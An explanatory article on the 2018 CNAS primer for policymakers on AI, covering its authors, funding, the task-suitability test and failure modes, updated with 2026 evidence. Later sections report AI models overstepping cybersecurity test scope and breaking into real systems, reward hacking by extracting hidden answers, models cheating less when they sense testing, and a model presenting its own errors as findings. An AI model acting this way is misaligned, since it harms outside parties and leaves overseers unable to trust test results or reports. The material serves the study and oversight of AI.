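# The CNAS primer "Artificial Intelligence: What Every Policymaker Needs to Know" (2018)

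## The report, its authors and the CNAS programme behind it

*Artificial Intelligence: What Every Policymaker Needs to Know* (2018) is an introductory report on artificial intelligence (AI) for people who make US national security policy or advise those who do. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published it on 19 June 2018. Paul Scharre and Michael C. Horowitz wrote the text, and Robert O. Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, wrote the preface. Work calls the report a primer. Scharre and Horowitz explain what machine learning is (methods that let a program improve by learning from data or feedback instead of following hand-written rules), what such programs do well, and how they go wrong.

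Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy founded CNAS in 2007. It is a nonprofit that describes itself as independent and bipartisan. Its work covers national security and defence generally, and AI was a fairly new subject there when the primer came out.

Scharre and Horowitz wrote the primer more than four years before ChatGPT, when the famous AI results were in board games and image recognition. One of the newest experiments they describe is from February 2018, when the company DeepMind trained a single system on 30 tasks in a simulated environment. They assume no technical background and mostly use everyday examples, such as how a machine might learn to tell an apple from a tomato.

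### One preface, three reports

In his preface, Work tells readers to expect four topics: the language and ideas of AI, its security applications, strategic competition, and the indirect effects of AI on global security. The primer covers only the first in depth. Scharre and Horowitz list the fields where AI has security uses and mention China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, but only in a few opening paragraphs. Nearly all the rest is about the technology, with some security examples.

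The rest of the series came out in July 2018. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2018), released on July 10, covers the security applications of AI and its indirect effects. CNAS's *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), released on July 25, covers competition between states. It ends with eleven recommendations to the US government, so it suits a reader looking for a national AI strategy better than the primer does. The primer's only concrete recommendation is more public spending on AI safety research.

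The three reports seem to have begun as a single document, though CNAS does not say so in any of them. In the third report, the authors warn that countries racing to be first may put aside the safety concerns "outlined in a previous section". The primer has such a section, but the third report does not. The third report's recommendation on safety also combines, almost word for word, a sentence from the end of the primer with one from the second report. Work may instead have written the preface for the whole series, and CNAS may have printed it at the front of the first part. That would explain the four promises but not the stray cross-reference.

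### The authors

Scharre came to AI through weapons policy, after years of work on how much a military should let machines decide. He had served in the US Army's 3rd Ranger Battalion and then worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, where, according to CNAS's biographical page *Paul Scharre*, he led the working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. In a March 2018 press briefing, Work said only that Scharre had "helped write" the department's first policy on lethal autonomous weapons, according to CNAS's *Transcript* (2018).

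Horowitz is a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who wrote a book on how military power spreads between countries. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, published a month before the primer, Horowitz (2018) argued that AI is closer to an enabling technology, such as electricity or the combustion engine, than to any particular weapon. The primer's first paragraph contains the same comparison.

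Work had left the Pentagon and was senior counselor for defense at CNAS. He told the March briefing that AI mattered as much as the Space Race had in the Cold War, and he favoured a national AI agency. His preface partly promotes the CNAS task force he was then co-chairing.

None of these three men made his career in machine learning. The primer explains other people's research to policymakers, and its technical claims rest on their papers, including one on AI safety whose first author, Dario Amodei, was then a research scientist at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic. This is not a great weakness in an introduction that cites its sources, but the primer contains no new experiments, and its evidence is only as good as the papers it cites.

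Five more people worked on the companion reports. Gregory C. Allen, an adjunct fellow at CNAS who had already completed a long report on AI and international security, contributed to both. Kara Frederick, Anthony Cho and Edoardo Saravalle joined Allen, Horowitz and Scharre on the second report. Saravalle was a researcher in CNAS's programme on energy, economics and security, which may be why that report contains so much about illicit finance. Elsa Kania, who had used Chinese-language documents to study the Chinese military's plans for AI, joined Allen, Horowitz and Scharre on the third.

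Both of the primer's authors are still working on the subject in 2026. Scharre is executive vice president of CNAS. Horowitz was a deputy assistant secretary of defense from 2022 to 2024, responsible for force development and emerging capabilities. He now directs Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, and is a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, according to his current biographies at both institutions. The CNAS author note for the second report still lists him at the Pentagon. In October 2026 Perry World House was promoting his podcast appearances on drones, AI and modern warfare.

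### The Initiative and the Task Force

The series is part of a larger programme, which *CNAS Launches Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Initiative* (Urwitz, 2017) announced on 25 July 2017, exactly a year before the third report. Scharre was to lead the Initiative, with Allen also involved, and it was to study how AI would affect the character of conflict and the balance of power. CNAS planned reports, articles, briefings and a day-long conference.

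The second piece was the Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and National Security, which CNAS (2018) launched on 15 March 2018, three months before the primer. Work chaired it together with Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, whose CNAS biography also records his move to Google Cloud as its head of AI. Scharre was executive director and Horowitz research director, so the same three people were behind both the primer and the Task Force. Work writes in the preface that the primer provides the Task Force's "intellectual vector", and he lists four subjects for it to discuss:

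- American leadership in AI research
- the federal government's ability to use AI
- safe and responsible use in national security
- defence against malicious uses

At the March briefing, Scharre had named a fifth: how the country would stay competitive while AI changed the economy. Work's list does not include it, though the second report covers much of it.

Fourteen ordinary members joined at the start. Several were academics, among them Mary Cummings of Duke University and Ed Felten of Princeton. Others came from companies, including Greg Akers of Cisco, Tom Arseneault of the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, and Shivon Zilis of Neuralink and OpenAI. Flournoy, the co-founder of CNAS, was a member from the consultancy WestExec Advisors.

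CNAS named SparkCognition, an AI firm in Austin, Texas, as its partner in the effort, which gave it a closer relationship than the other companies had. The firm's founder, Amir Husain, was a member and spoke at the launch. He told reporters that national security was one of SparkCognition's three lines of business, that it was working with the Air Force on using AI in decision-making, and that it had other defence projects he could not discuss. Describing the purpose of the partnership in CNAS's announcement, he said, "We hope to further shape public discussions on this crucial topic."

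Work expected the job to take 18 months, but the task force ran until 2023, according to the title of a later CNAS page, *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and National Security (2018–2023)*. In August 2021 CNAS (2021) announced that Sarah Sewall of IQT, an investment fund that serves the US intelligence agencies, was the new co-chair and Martijn Rasser the new executive director. By then the membership had roughly doubled and included people from OpenAI, Google, Lockheed Martin, Leidos and Booz Allen. Husain and Arseneault were no longer listed.

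CNAS's work on AI has grown since. *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability* describes what is now its main AI project, with staff from four of the think tank's programmes. Some of the project's topics, such as ways to make military AI safe and trustworthy, would have been familiar in 2018. It also studies less familiar ones, including the control of computing hardware as a policy tool and the risk that people lose control of AI agents. The primer's account of narrow systems, each confined to one domain, does not include that risk. In November 2025 the think tank's technology programme issued another report on AI, whose authors thank Scharre for his comments on earlier drafts. A 2026 CNAS report, *Sovereign Agents*, starts from disclosures that summer by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, each of which said its AI agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity evaluations.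 In November 2026 CNAS published a commentary on the new US rule about Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips.

### Money and independence

CNAS names no funder in the web edition of the primer. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, is often mentioned in connection with CNAS and AI. It was already funding CNAS when Scharre and Horowitz were writing, but that money was for the work of Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy. Open Philanthropy said at the time that the $260,000 grant would support him in finishing a manuscript on technological risk, hosting a workshop and giving about four speeches. In a later record, *Center for a New American Security*, Open Philanthropy dates the grant to August 2017 and says it produced Danzig's report *Technology Roulette*. The same record lists a renewal of $400,352 in September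 2018, also for Danzig.

In October 2020, two years after the primer, Open Philanthropy recommended $116,744 for Scharre's own projects on AI and security. Further support of $101,187 followed in September 2021 for a working group on the risks of military AI, with experts from the United States, Russia, China and Europe, according to *Center for a New American Security* by Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's partner foundation. Open Philanthropy also made a planning grant of $24,350 so that CNAS could explore possible projects on AI governance.

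Later grants were much larger. Good Ventures lists $5,149,398 over three years from July 2022 for work on AI policy and governance, a figure it updated in April 2024, and a follow-on grant of $8,324,325 over another three years, or nearly $2.8 million a year. InfluenceWatch's *Center for a New American Security* puts the think tank's total revenue in 2024 at about $14.1 million. Coefficient Giving also pays for the current AI Security and Stability project. So a single donor now matters a great deal to CNAS's AI work, but there is no sign that it paid for the primer.

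The sharper complaints about CNAS concern other donors. In February 2021 the Revolving Door Project's *New Report Finds "Serious Conflicts Of Interest"* (2021) accused the think tank of making several policy recommendations that would directly benefit its donors, including military contractors and foreign governments. The watchdog group took up the subject because the incoming Biden administration had picked more than a dozen former CNAS staff and affiliates. Current Affairs' *The Insidious Influence of the Arms Industry on Foreign Policy* (2021) named Northrop Grumman, Raytheon, Lockheed Martin and BAE Systems among the top donors. A BAE Systems executive was also on the original Task Force.

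CNAS addresses concerns about donor influence through its policy on intellectual independence. It keeps sole editorial control over its publications and takes no institutional positions, so a report expresses only its authors' views. When Responsible Statecraft (2021) asked about conflicts of interest, a CNAS spokesman pointed to that policy and to the list of donors on the think tank's website. The Responsible Statecraft writer had noted that companies may pay a think tank because it already agrees with them, or the think tank may come to agree because they pay. Editorial control prevents donors from rewriting drafts, but it does less to limit their influence over the choice of subjects or who gets a seat on a task force.

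This probably has little bearing on the primer. Its one concrete request is for research into robust, reliable and explainable systems, and its longest passages describe how AI fails, which is unlikely to help sell AI to the Pentagon. The concern applies more to the third report, which urges the government to remove barriers and bring AI tools into its operations quickly. A company like SparkCognition would gain from that. The advice may still be right, and a shared interest doesn't prove influence, but readers should know about the interest.

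### Who used the primer

There are at least two documented uses. In September 2018 the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, held a workshop on how AI might affect nuclear deterrence. Loss (2018), in *Annotated Bibliography for Workshop*, listed the primer among the readings for the first panel, alongside Horowitz's article from May, and the third report among those for the second. He summarises the primer as covering what AI is, what it is good for, and its safety concerns and vulnerabilities, and mentions strategic competition only in his entry for the third report. The workshop's organisers wanted to bring policymakers together with scholars and technical experts, which is close to the audience Work had in mind, but we don't know which participants read the primer.

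The other case is weaker evidence of the primer's reach, because Horowitz is quoting himself. He co-wrote the introduction to *Policy Roundtable: Artificial Intelligence and International Security*, a collection in the Texas National Security Review. He and his co-authors cite the primer's passage on how current AI systems lack the general-purpose reasoning that people use to move between tasks. They use it to explain why a program that wins at Go or on a quiz show can still break down outside the game.

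## Judging whether a task suits AI

Scharre and Horowitz define artificial intelligence as the field that tries to make machines intelligent, and they measure intelligence by how well a system finds the best way to its goals "in a wide range of environments". The definition is a slightly awkward fit, because nearly every system they describe works in only one environment. For someone deciding whether to buy or fund an AI system, it is less useful than the primer's set of distinctions, which leads to a short test of which tasks machine learning can do as well as people.

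### Rules, learning and data

The oldest distinction is between programs that follow rules and programs that learn. For the early "expert systems", people wrote down what the computer should do in each situation. This works for tax forms but works badly for telling an apple from a tomato. Both are red, round and shiny with green stems, and the difference is hard to write down, even though a small child can see it. Given enough pictures labelled "apple" or "tomato", a learning program picks up the difference without anyone stating it.

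In supervised learning, a program learns from labelled examples. In unsupervised learning, it looks for patterns in unlabelled data. It might sort bank transactions into clusters by time, amount and sender, and a payment that fits no cluster may be fraud. In reinforcement learning, the program acts, gets a score and changes its actions to raise the score. In 2014 DeepMind used this method on 49 Atari games, with only the screen's pixels and the score as input, and the program played near or above human level at more than half of them. A government agency would need to supply people to label examples for supervised learning, a large set of raw records for unsupervised learning, or an environment that scores the program's actions for reinforcement learning.

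A deep neural network, which is made of layers of simple computing units, can learn in any of these ways. For image recognition, the pixels go in, signals pass through the "hidden" layers, and a label comes out. Training changes the strength of the connections until the network produces the right labels. A generative adversarial network trains two such networks against each other. One makes fake pictures, for example of dogs, while the other learns to tell them from real ones, and both improve with each round. Scharre and Horowitz mention this method because people had used it to make deepfakes.

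### The three conditions

About halfway through the primer there is a sentence that works as a test. Machine learning can "sometimes" match or beat people at a task that has:

- a clear measure of better performance
- a sufficiently bounded set of options
- training data, or a way to generate it artificially

The board game Go passes easily. Every game ends in a win or a loss, so the measure of success is clear. The rules fix which moves are legal, so the options are bounded, even though the game has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions. Data is plentiful too. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo on 30 million human moves and then had it play against itself. In 2016, AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. The next version, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days and then beat the earlier version 100 games to zero. Self-play works so well in Go because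 a simulated game is the same as a real one.

A "bounded" set of options seems to mean one that someone can specify in advance. It can't mean one small enough to search completely. Researchers solved checkers that way in 2007, by calculating the best move for every relevant position, roughly 10¹⁴ of them, but nobody can do that for Go.

Commanding a battle meets none of the three conditions. Scharre and Horowitz's remarks on the "fog and friction" of war supply part of the argument, though they don't work through this example. A commander has to weigh casualties against ground, time and the risk of a wider war, and no single score combines these. The enemy can do things that nobody has listed. Real battles are few and differ from one another, and militaries find it hard to simulate war realistically. Mary Cummings, a member of the original Task Force, made a similar argument in her essay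 for the *Policy Roundtable* that Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues introduced. She wrote that computers beat people at searching a large space of known options but do much worse at tasks that require judgement under uncertainty, and war is the standard example of uncertainty.

Some smaller jobs within a battle can still pass the test. Finding vehicles in drone video, the first assignment of the Pentagon's Project Maven, has right answers, fixed categories and plenty of footage. It therefore makes sense to apply the test to each part of a job separately.

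Informed people also disagree about some cases in the middle. Scharre and Horowitz treat the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which IBM's Watson won in 2011, as much more open-ended than any board game. Cummings groups it with chess and Go as a game with many but known choices. The primer's description seems more accurate, since a clue can be about almost anything. But Cummings also notes that Watson was widely considered a failure when IBM extended it to medicine, so its quiz win was poor evidence that it could handle open-ended work.

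A task that doesn't meet the three conditions for reaching human performance may still be worth giving to a machine. Scharre and Horowitz point out that a system below that level can be useful if it is cheaper, faster or easier to use on a large scale. Their example is machine translation, which in 2018 was worse than the best human translators but good enough for some purposes.

### Four uses and six reasons for autonomy

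The primer lists four general uses for AI. Classification means sorting things into known categories, such as medical images or song genres. Anomaly detection means finding whatever departs from the routine, including malware no one has seen before. Prediction covers film recommendations and weather forecasts. It also covers predictive policing and estimates of how long dying patients will live, uses that Scharre and Horowitz call ethically thorny. For optimisation, they cite DeepMind's work on Google's data centres, which cut the energy needed for cooling by 40 percent.

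Some of these uses meet the three conditions better than others. An energy bill is a clear measure of success. Predictive policing has a much worse one, because arrest records show only where the police made arrests, which isn't everywhere that crime happened.

Scharre and Horowitz then give six reasons to let a machine act by itself:

- It lets less skilled people do skilled work, as tax software does.
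- Copying software costs almost nothing, so one skill can spread very widely.
- Machines react faster than people, for example in high-frequency trading.
- They can be more precise. The experimental X-47B drone landed more exactly than any human pilot could.
- They don't get tired of watching a nuclear power plant or a computer network.
- They can work out of contact with people, like the underwater gliders that spend months at sea.

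All six are advantages an organisation gains if the machine makes good decisions, but they are not reasons to think it will. Some help attackers just as much. The paper's examples of cheap copying include automated spear phishing, in which a program sends deceptive messages tailored to each victim.

### Mistakes in the lesson

Scharre and Horowitz correctly describe deep learning as machine learning with neural networks. A few paragraphs later, however, they say that not all AI uses machine learning and put neural networks first in their list of "other forms of AI". The list also includes evolutionary algorithms and Bayesian statistics, which both overlap with machine learning. An official who trusted the list might approve a neural network without asking what data its makers had trained it on.

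The primer makes a harmless arithmetic error about Go. It gives chess between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰ positions and Go about 10¹⁷⁰, then calls Go "roughly" 10¹⁰⁰, or a googol, times more complex. By those figures the ratio is at least 10¹²⁰, so "more than a googol" would have been right.

The third mistake concerns Dota 2, a computer game in which players fight in real time and cannot see everything their opponents do. In 2017 OpenAI's program beat top professionals in one-on-one matches. Scharre and Horowitz write that the program, like AlphaGo, began with supervised learning from human play. But OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017), published on the day of the public match, says the program learned "from scratch by self-play" and used no imitation learning.

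The confusion may come from a second OpenAI post five days later, *More on Dota 2* (2017), which the primer quotes. The post describes a collection of 5.8 million expert games, but as a starting point for the full five-against-five game, which OpenAI had not yet attempted. The one-against-one program did get some human help, which OpenAI calls "coaching". Staff chose which combinations of items it could buy and trained one opening manoeuvre separately. When a professional beat it by buying an unusual item early, they added his purchases to the allowed combinations.

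This mistake affects the data condition because a reader could conclude that machine learning in a messy new field needs a stock of expert examples, when a good simulator may be enough. The full game later provided more evidence of this when OpenAI Five, after ten months of training, beat the world champions, Team OG, on 13 April 2019. *Dota 2 with large scale deep reinforcement learning*, by Berner and colleagues, attributes the result to self-play with existing methods on a much larger scale.

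### Is AI still narrow?

The whole lesson rests on the premise that AI is narrow. A person can make coffee, take a work call and then put a toddler's shoes on, but no machine in 2018 had that range. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, but each game needed a separately trained version. When a system learned a new task, it often lost the ability to do the old one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

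Scharre and Horowitz reported some exceptions. DeepMind's system for 30 simulated tasks kept its old skills as it learned new ones, and some of those skills helped it with other tasks. Google's software could translate Portuguese to Spanish after training only on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish. The two also called progress towards general systems a key uncertainty. Their description was fair for its time, but they left out the Transformer, a network design from 2017 that became the basis of large language models. Such a model trains largely by predicting text, so almost anything people have written can serve as data, and one model learns many skills at once.

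By 2026 the premise no longer holds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a single model that fills in forms, does research, analyses scientific data, builds websites and tests software. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, another general model, shows the kind of transfer AlphaZero lacked, because it controls robots in tasks for which it had no specific training. It beat most systems built for controlling robots on a test with a simulated two-armed robot, according to Anthropic's announcement, quoted in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

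The benchmark described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) tests for this more directly. It is a set of small games on a coloured grid, and the player has to work out the rules and even the goal without instructions. The foundation had ten members of the public try each game and kept only games that at least two of them finished, which is what its figure of 100% for humans means. To score a level, the foundation divides a good human's number of moves by the AI's and squares the result. A model that takes 100 moves where the human takes 10 gets (10/100)², or 1%.

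In March 2026 the best model scored 0.50%. By October OpenAI had reported 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, which needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models but 70.3% on the standard setup, where Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

The standard scores are probably the better guide to how a model handles something new, because outside help can change the results a lot. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that an older Claude model, with software that researchers had built around it, went from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation also believes that developers had, on purpose or by accident, trained models on puzzles much like its earlier tests, and this could explain some of the 2026 gain too. Even so, a rise from under 1% to over 70% in eight months is hard to reconcile with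 the view that each AI system does only one thing.

AI has taken longer to become capable of paid work. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects, such as floor plans, advertisements and 3D models, and measures how often an AI's result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a record of 15.8% by July 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% in November. The best model now does about two in five of these projects acceptably, across trades that have little in common. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls the model "almost" a general AI because it still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks.

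### The condition that still predicts failure

Of the three conditions, a clear measure of success has held up best. GPT-6 Astra scored nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI-3, where a level is either won or not, but only about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, where work is judged by whether a paying client would accept it.

Epoch AI, a research group, found the same pattern when it tried to automate its own work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded six models by the standards Epoch uses for its employees. The two best models met 65% of those standards on average, and every piece of work would still have had to be revised or discarded. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended tasks that need judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, and then presented those failures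 as a key finding about the models it was testing. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Claude Fable 5.1 made a cluttered one. But it had become good enough at basic charts that Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it.

The November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), had similar results. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious handicap in jobs where the worker has to decide whether the result is good.

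The other two conditions now matter less. There are countless ways to write a program, yet coding is among the things models do best, so a bounded set of options no longer seems necessary if something can check the answer. Data still matters, but a general model already has a lot of knowledge, so a buyer may not need a separate dataset for each task. *ARC-AGI-3* has a newer version of the test with only two conditions: the model must know enough about the field, and the field must give exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. Commanding a battle would fail the feedback condition even if the model had read every military history.

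A clear measure of success does not fully explain how well AI does a task, though. The Remote Labor Index has no exact score either, yet the best result on it rose more than sixteenfold in about a year. Some failures on the index come from weak skills with professional software. GPT-5.5, for instance, delivered a crude 3D model of a bathroom along with an attractive picture of the room made with an image generator. The Center for AI Safety also lists transcribing music among the quick jobs that models still could not do in July, even though a transcription is much easier to mark right or wrong than an advertisement.

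## Checking how an AI system can fail

An AI system can fail even at a task that suits it, and the CNAS primer has a long chapter on how. This table turns the types of failure Scharre and Horowitz describe into a checklist. The remedies are theirs, but the warning signs are inferences from their examples.

| Failure | Warning sign | Remedy in the primer |
|---|---|---|
| Brittleness | Users will face conditions the designers did not plan for | Human supervisors who can step in |
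| Unpredictability | The system chooses its own steps towards a goal | Realistic testing |
| Lack of explanation | Nobody can say what led to an answer | Research on explainable methods |
| Badly specified goal | The score leaves out something that matters, or can rise without the job getting done | None |
| Overfitting and changed conditions | Results are much worse on new data | More representative training data |
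| Bias | The goal or the data reflect the designers' habits, or the data come from somewhere unlike the place of use | None |
| System accident | The system reacts to other automated systems faster than people can | Automatic "circuit breakers" |
| Misunderstanding by the user | The users did not design the system | None |
| Poisoning and adversarial examples | Outsiders can affect the training data or the inputs | None that works |

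The primer offers no defence against adversarial examples, which is understandable because researchers had no working one in 2018. But Scharre and Horowitz could at least have recommended training for users.

### Brittleness, surprises and explanations

A brittle system works well until its circumstances change, then fails suddenly because it cannot detect that its usual behaviour no longer fits. Language models cope with many more situations than the narrow systems of 2018 did, but they can still be wrong about the situation they are in. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left them online. Whoever set up the tests is partly to blame, since a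 person given the same instructions might have made the same mistake.

Unpredictability can cause trouble even when nothing has changed. Designers give a system a goal and let it choose the steps, and sometimes it chooses steps that the user would never have allowed. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If the runs were independent, a tester who did only three would have had about an even chance of seeing nothing wrong, and one who did ten would still have had about a one in ten chance. Realistic tests therefore also have to be repeated many times.

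The cause of a failure is harder to find when an AI system can't explain its output. A deep neural network that recognises a school bus stores what it has learned in the strengths of its connections, so it can't show which features it used. A doctor deciding whether to trust a system's diagnosis would want to know which features it was based on.

Researchers have made some progress on this since 2018. Anthropic's audits now include a review with interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the internal states suggested that the model thought it was being tested and made a substantive choice partly for that reason, compared with 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little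 about how this changed the model's behaviour, which makes it hard to know how far to discount a good test result.

### Knight Capital and its supervisors

Scharre and Horowitz's main example of unpredictability is Knight Capital, a US trading firm. In 2012 its software made 4 million erroneous trades in 45 minutes, costing the firm $460 million. The software was simple compared with machine learning, so they use the case to show that even ordinary automation can surprise its owners.

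The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) explains much of what happened. Knight was putting new code on eight servers, and a technician missed one. That server still held a function the firm had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that turned it on. The old function had used a counter to stop sending orders once a customer's order was filled, but Knight moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the function. On 1 August 2012, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, which kept sending orders even after those were filled. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented this.

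Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error, but the firm had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account. Their monitoring tool didn't show the account's $2 million limit, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Staff then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made the old function run on those as well.

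The primer's advice on brittleness relies on human supervisors to notice a failure and step in. Yet it also warns that in cyberspace or electronic warfare, machines may interact too fast for people to respond, and it doesn't reconcile the two points. A supervisor is useful when a few minutes of error do little damage, but at Knight Capital a five-minute discussion cost about $50 million.

The primer's passage on stock markets has a better remedy for fast systems. Exchanges use circuit breakers, which automatically halt trading in a stock when its price moves too quickly, and these tripped more than 1,200 times on one day in 2015. Knight Capital had no such control on the software that sent its orders. When the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, it also faulted the firm for failing to compare the orders leaving that software with those entering it. With an automatic stop, people supervise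 in advance by setting the limits. This works for trading because a firm can usually stop safely, but an air-defence system that shuts down during an attack may be more dangerous than one that makes mistakes.

Human supervisors can also have too much material to review themselves. After the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. Its first, narrower search had missed one of the four incidents.

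### Goals that leave something out

Designers can specify a goal that differs from the one they intended. A side effect occurs when the system does its job but damages something the goal left out, as when a cleaning robot knocks over a vase. Reward hacking occurs when the system raises its score without doing the job. For example, a program in a boat-racing game circled a group of targets that kept reappearing, because hitting them earned more points than finishing the race.

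The primer's security example is an imagined program that defends a network against malware. The program might learn that people introduce most of the malware and respond by locking them out, which Scharre and Horowitz count as a side effect. Or it could take a computer offline to prevent infection, which they count as reward hacking. The distinction is slight here, since both actions keep out malware by making the system largely useless.

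An example with invented numbers shows what fixing the goal involves. Suppose the program's score is −M, where M is the number of infections in a month. With 20 infections the score is −20, and locking everyone out raises it to 0. The designers could change the score to −M − cH, where H is the number of working hours lost and c is the penalty for each hour. If a lockout loses 10,000 hours, it lowers the score when c is above 0.002. At that value, one infection counts as much as 500 lost hours. Someone has to choose this exchange rate, which is more a policy decision than a programming one.

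The new score would also discourage the program from taking computers offline, but it may leave another loophole. If M counts only the infections that the program itself reports, the program can get a perfect score by not looking for any. The primer describes a similar real case, in which a program deleted the files containing the correct answers and got full marks.

### Reward hacking in current models

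Most of the primer's examples come from games and simulations. By 2026, reward hacking had become common in models used for programming, where automatic tests often determine whether an answer passes. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run on its standard setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

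METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a human if the model can complete it half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a huge margin of error. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust, so a buyer who saw only one would have a poor idea of what the model can do.

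Rates of cheating vary widely between tests. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), they ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. But the slightly later Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45% of a set of impossible coding problems, according to *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card (a developer's safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of them, or 20% when its instructions discouraged cheating.

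The difficulty of the tasks probably explains much of the difference. Opus 4.5 succeeded at 88.5% of the benchmark's tasks, so it seldom needed to cheat, whereas a model can pass an impossible problem only by cheating. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that nearly every model searched for the answer, mostly on the hardest problems, even in an environment where the answer could not leak. A buyer who tests a model only on easy tasks will therefore miss most of its reward hacking.

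Further training doesn't necessarily help. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), models played small text-based games with a visible score and a hidden safety score. Frontier models got high visible scores but did badly on safety. Reinforcement learning did not fix this in smaller models, because they settled on a strategy that earned rewards before they came across the safe one. Those models had at most 14 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths), so the result may not apply to the largest models.

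There are signs of improvement, but they are hard to interpret. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on an unfinished benchmark, against about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But when peralice added a line to one test saying that it measured agents' behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it is right, some of the improvement may disappear when the model doesn't think anyone is testing it.

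CNAS (2026) has since applied this problem to defence. An imperfect logistics program wastes some resources, but one that has learned the wrong goal keeps working towards it. The military may not discover which kind it has until it deploys the program.

### Data from the wrong conditions

Overfitting means a system has learned its training examples too exactly and missed the general idea behind them. A system that has learned the right idea can still fail in conditions its training data did not cover. Scharre and Horowitz mention a video in which a toddler asked Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, for a children's song and it searched for adult content. Recordings of small children in the training data might have prevented this mistake.

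"Artificial Intelligence: What Every Policymaker Needs to Know" uses "bias" broadly, to mean any departure from a standard. Bias can come from the system's goal, as with a self-driving car that always obeys the speed limit even when keeping up with traffic would be safer. It can also come from the data. A chess program that learns from human games may prefer moves that people find easy to think of, which helps it imitate a person but makes it worse at winning.

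Both problems are worse in war, where realistic data is scarce. A shop can test a system on real customers for a month and correct it, but an army may discover the bias only in combat. The Pentagon also lacks standardised, comprehensive safety benchmarks for AI, especially for open-ended uses, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*. Even good benchmarks would leave some doubt. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

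### Accidents with other systems and with users

In a system accident, the parts fail in combination even though each may work as intended. In 2011, two pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other and raised the price of a biology textbook to $23,698,655.93. Scharre and Horowitz worry most about rival systems like these, which competitors keep secret from each other.

AI agents now also work in teams, which can fail even when all the members share a goal. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked one Claude agent and a team of nine (a project manager and eight programmers) to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient, but no software could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so it had to catch at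 least 27 of them. Treating those 27 at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 each would cost $1,445 a patient on average, so the agents had to choose between the safety target and the budget.

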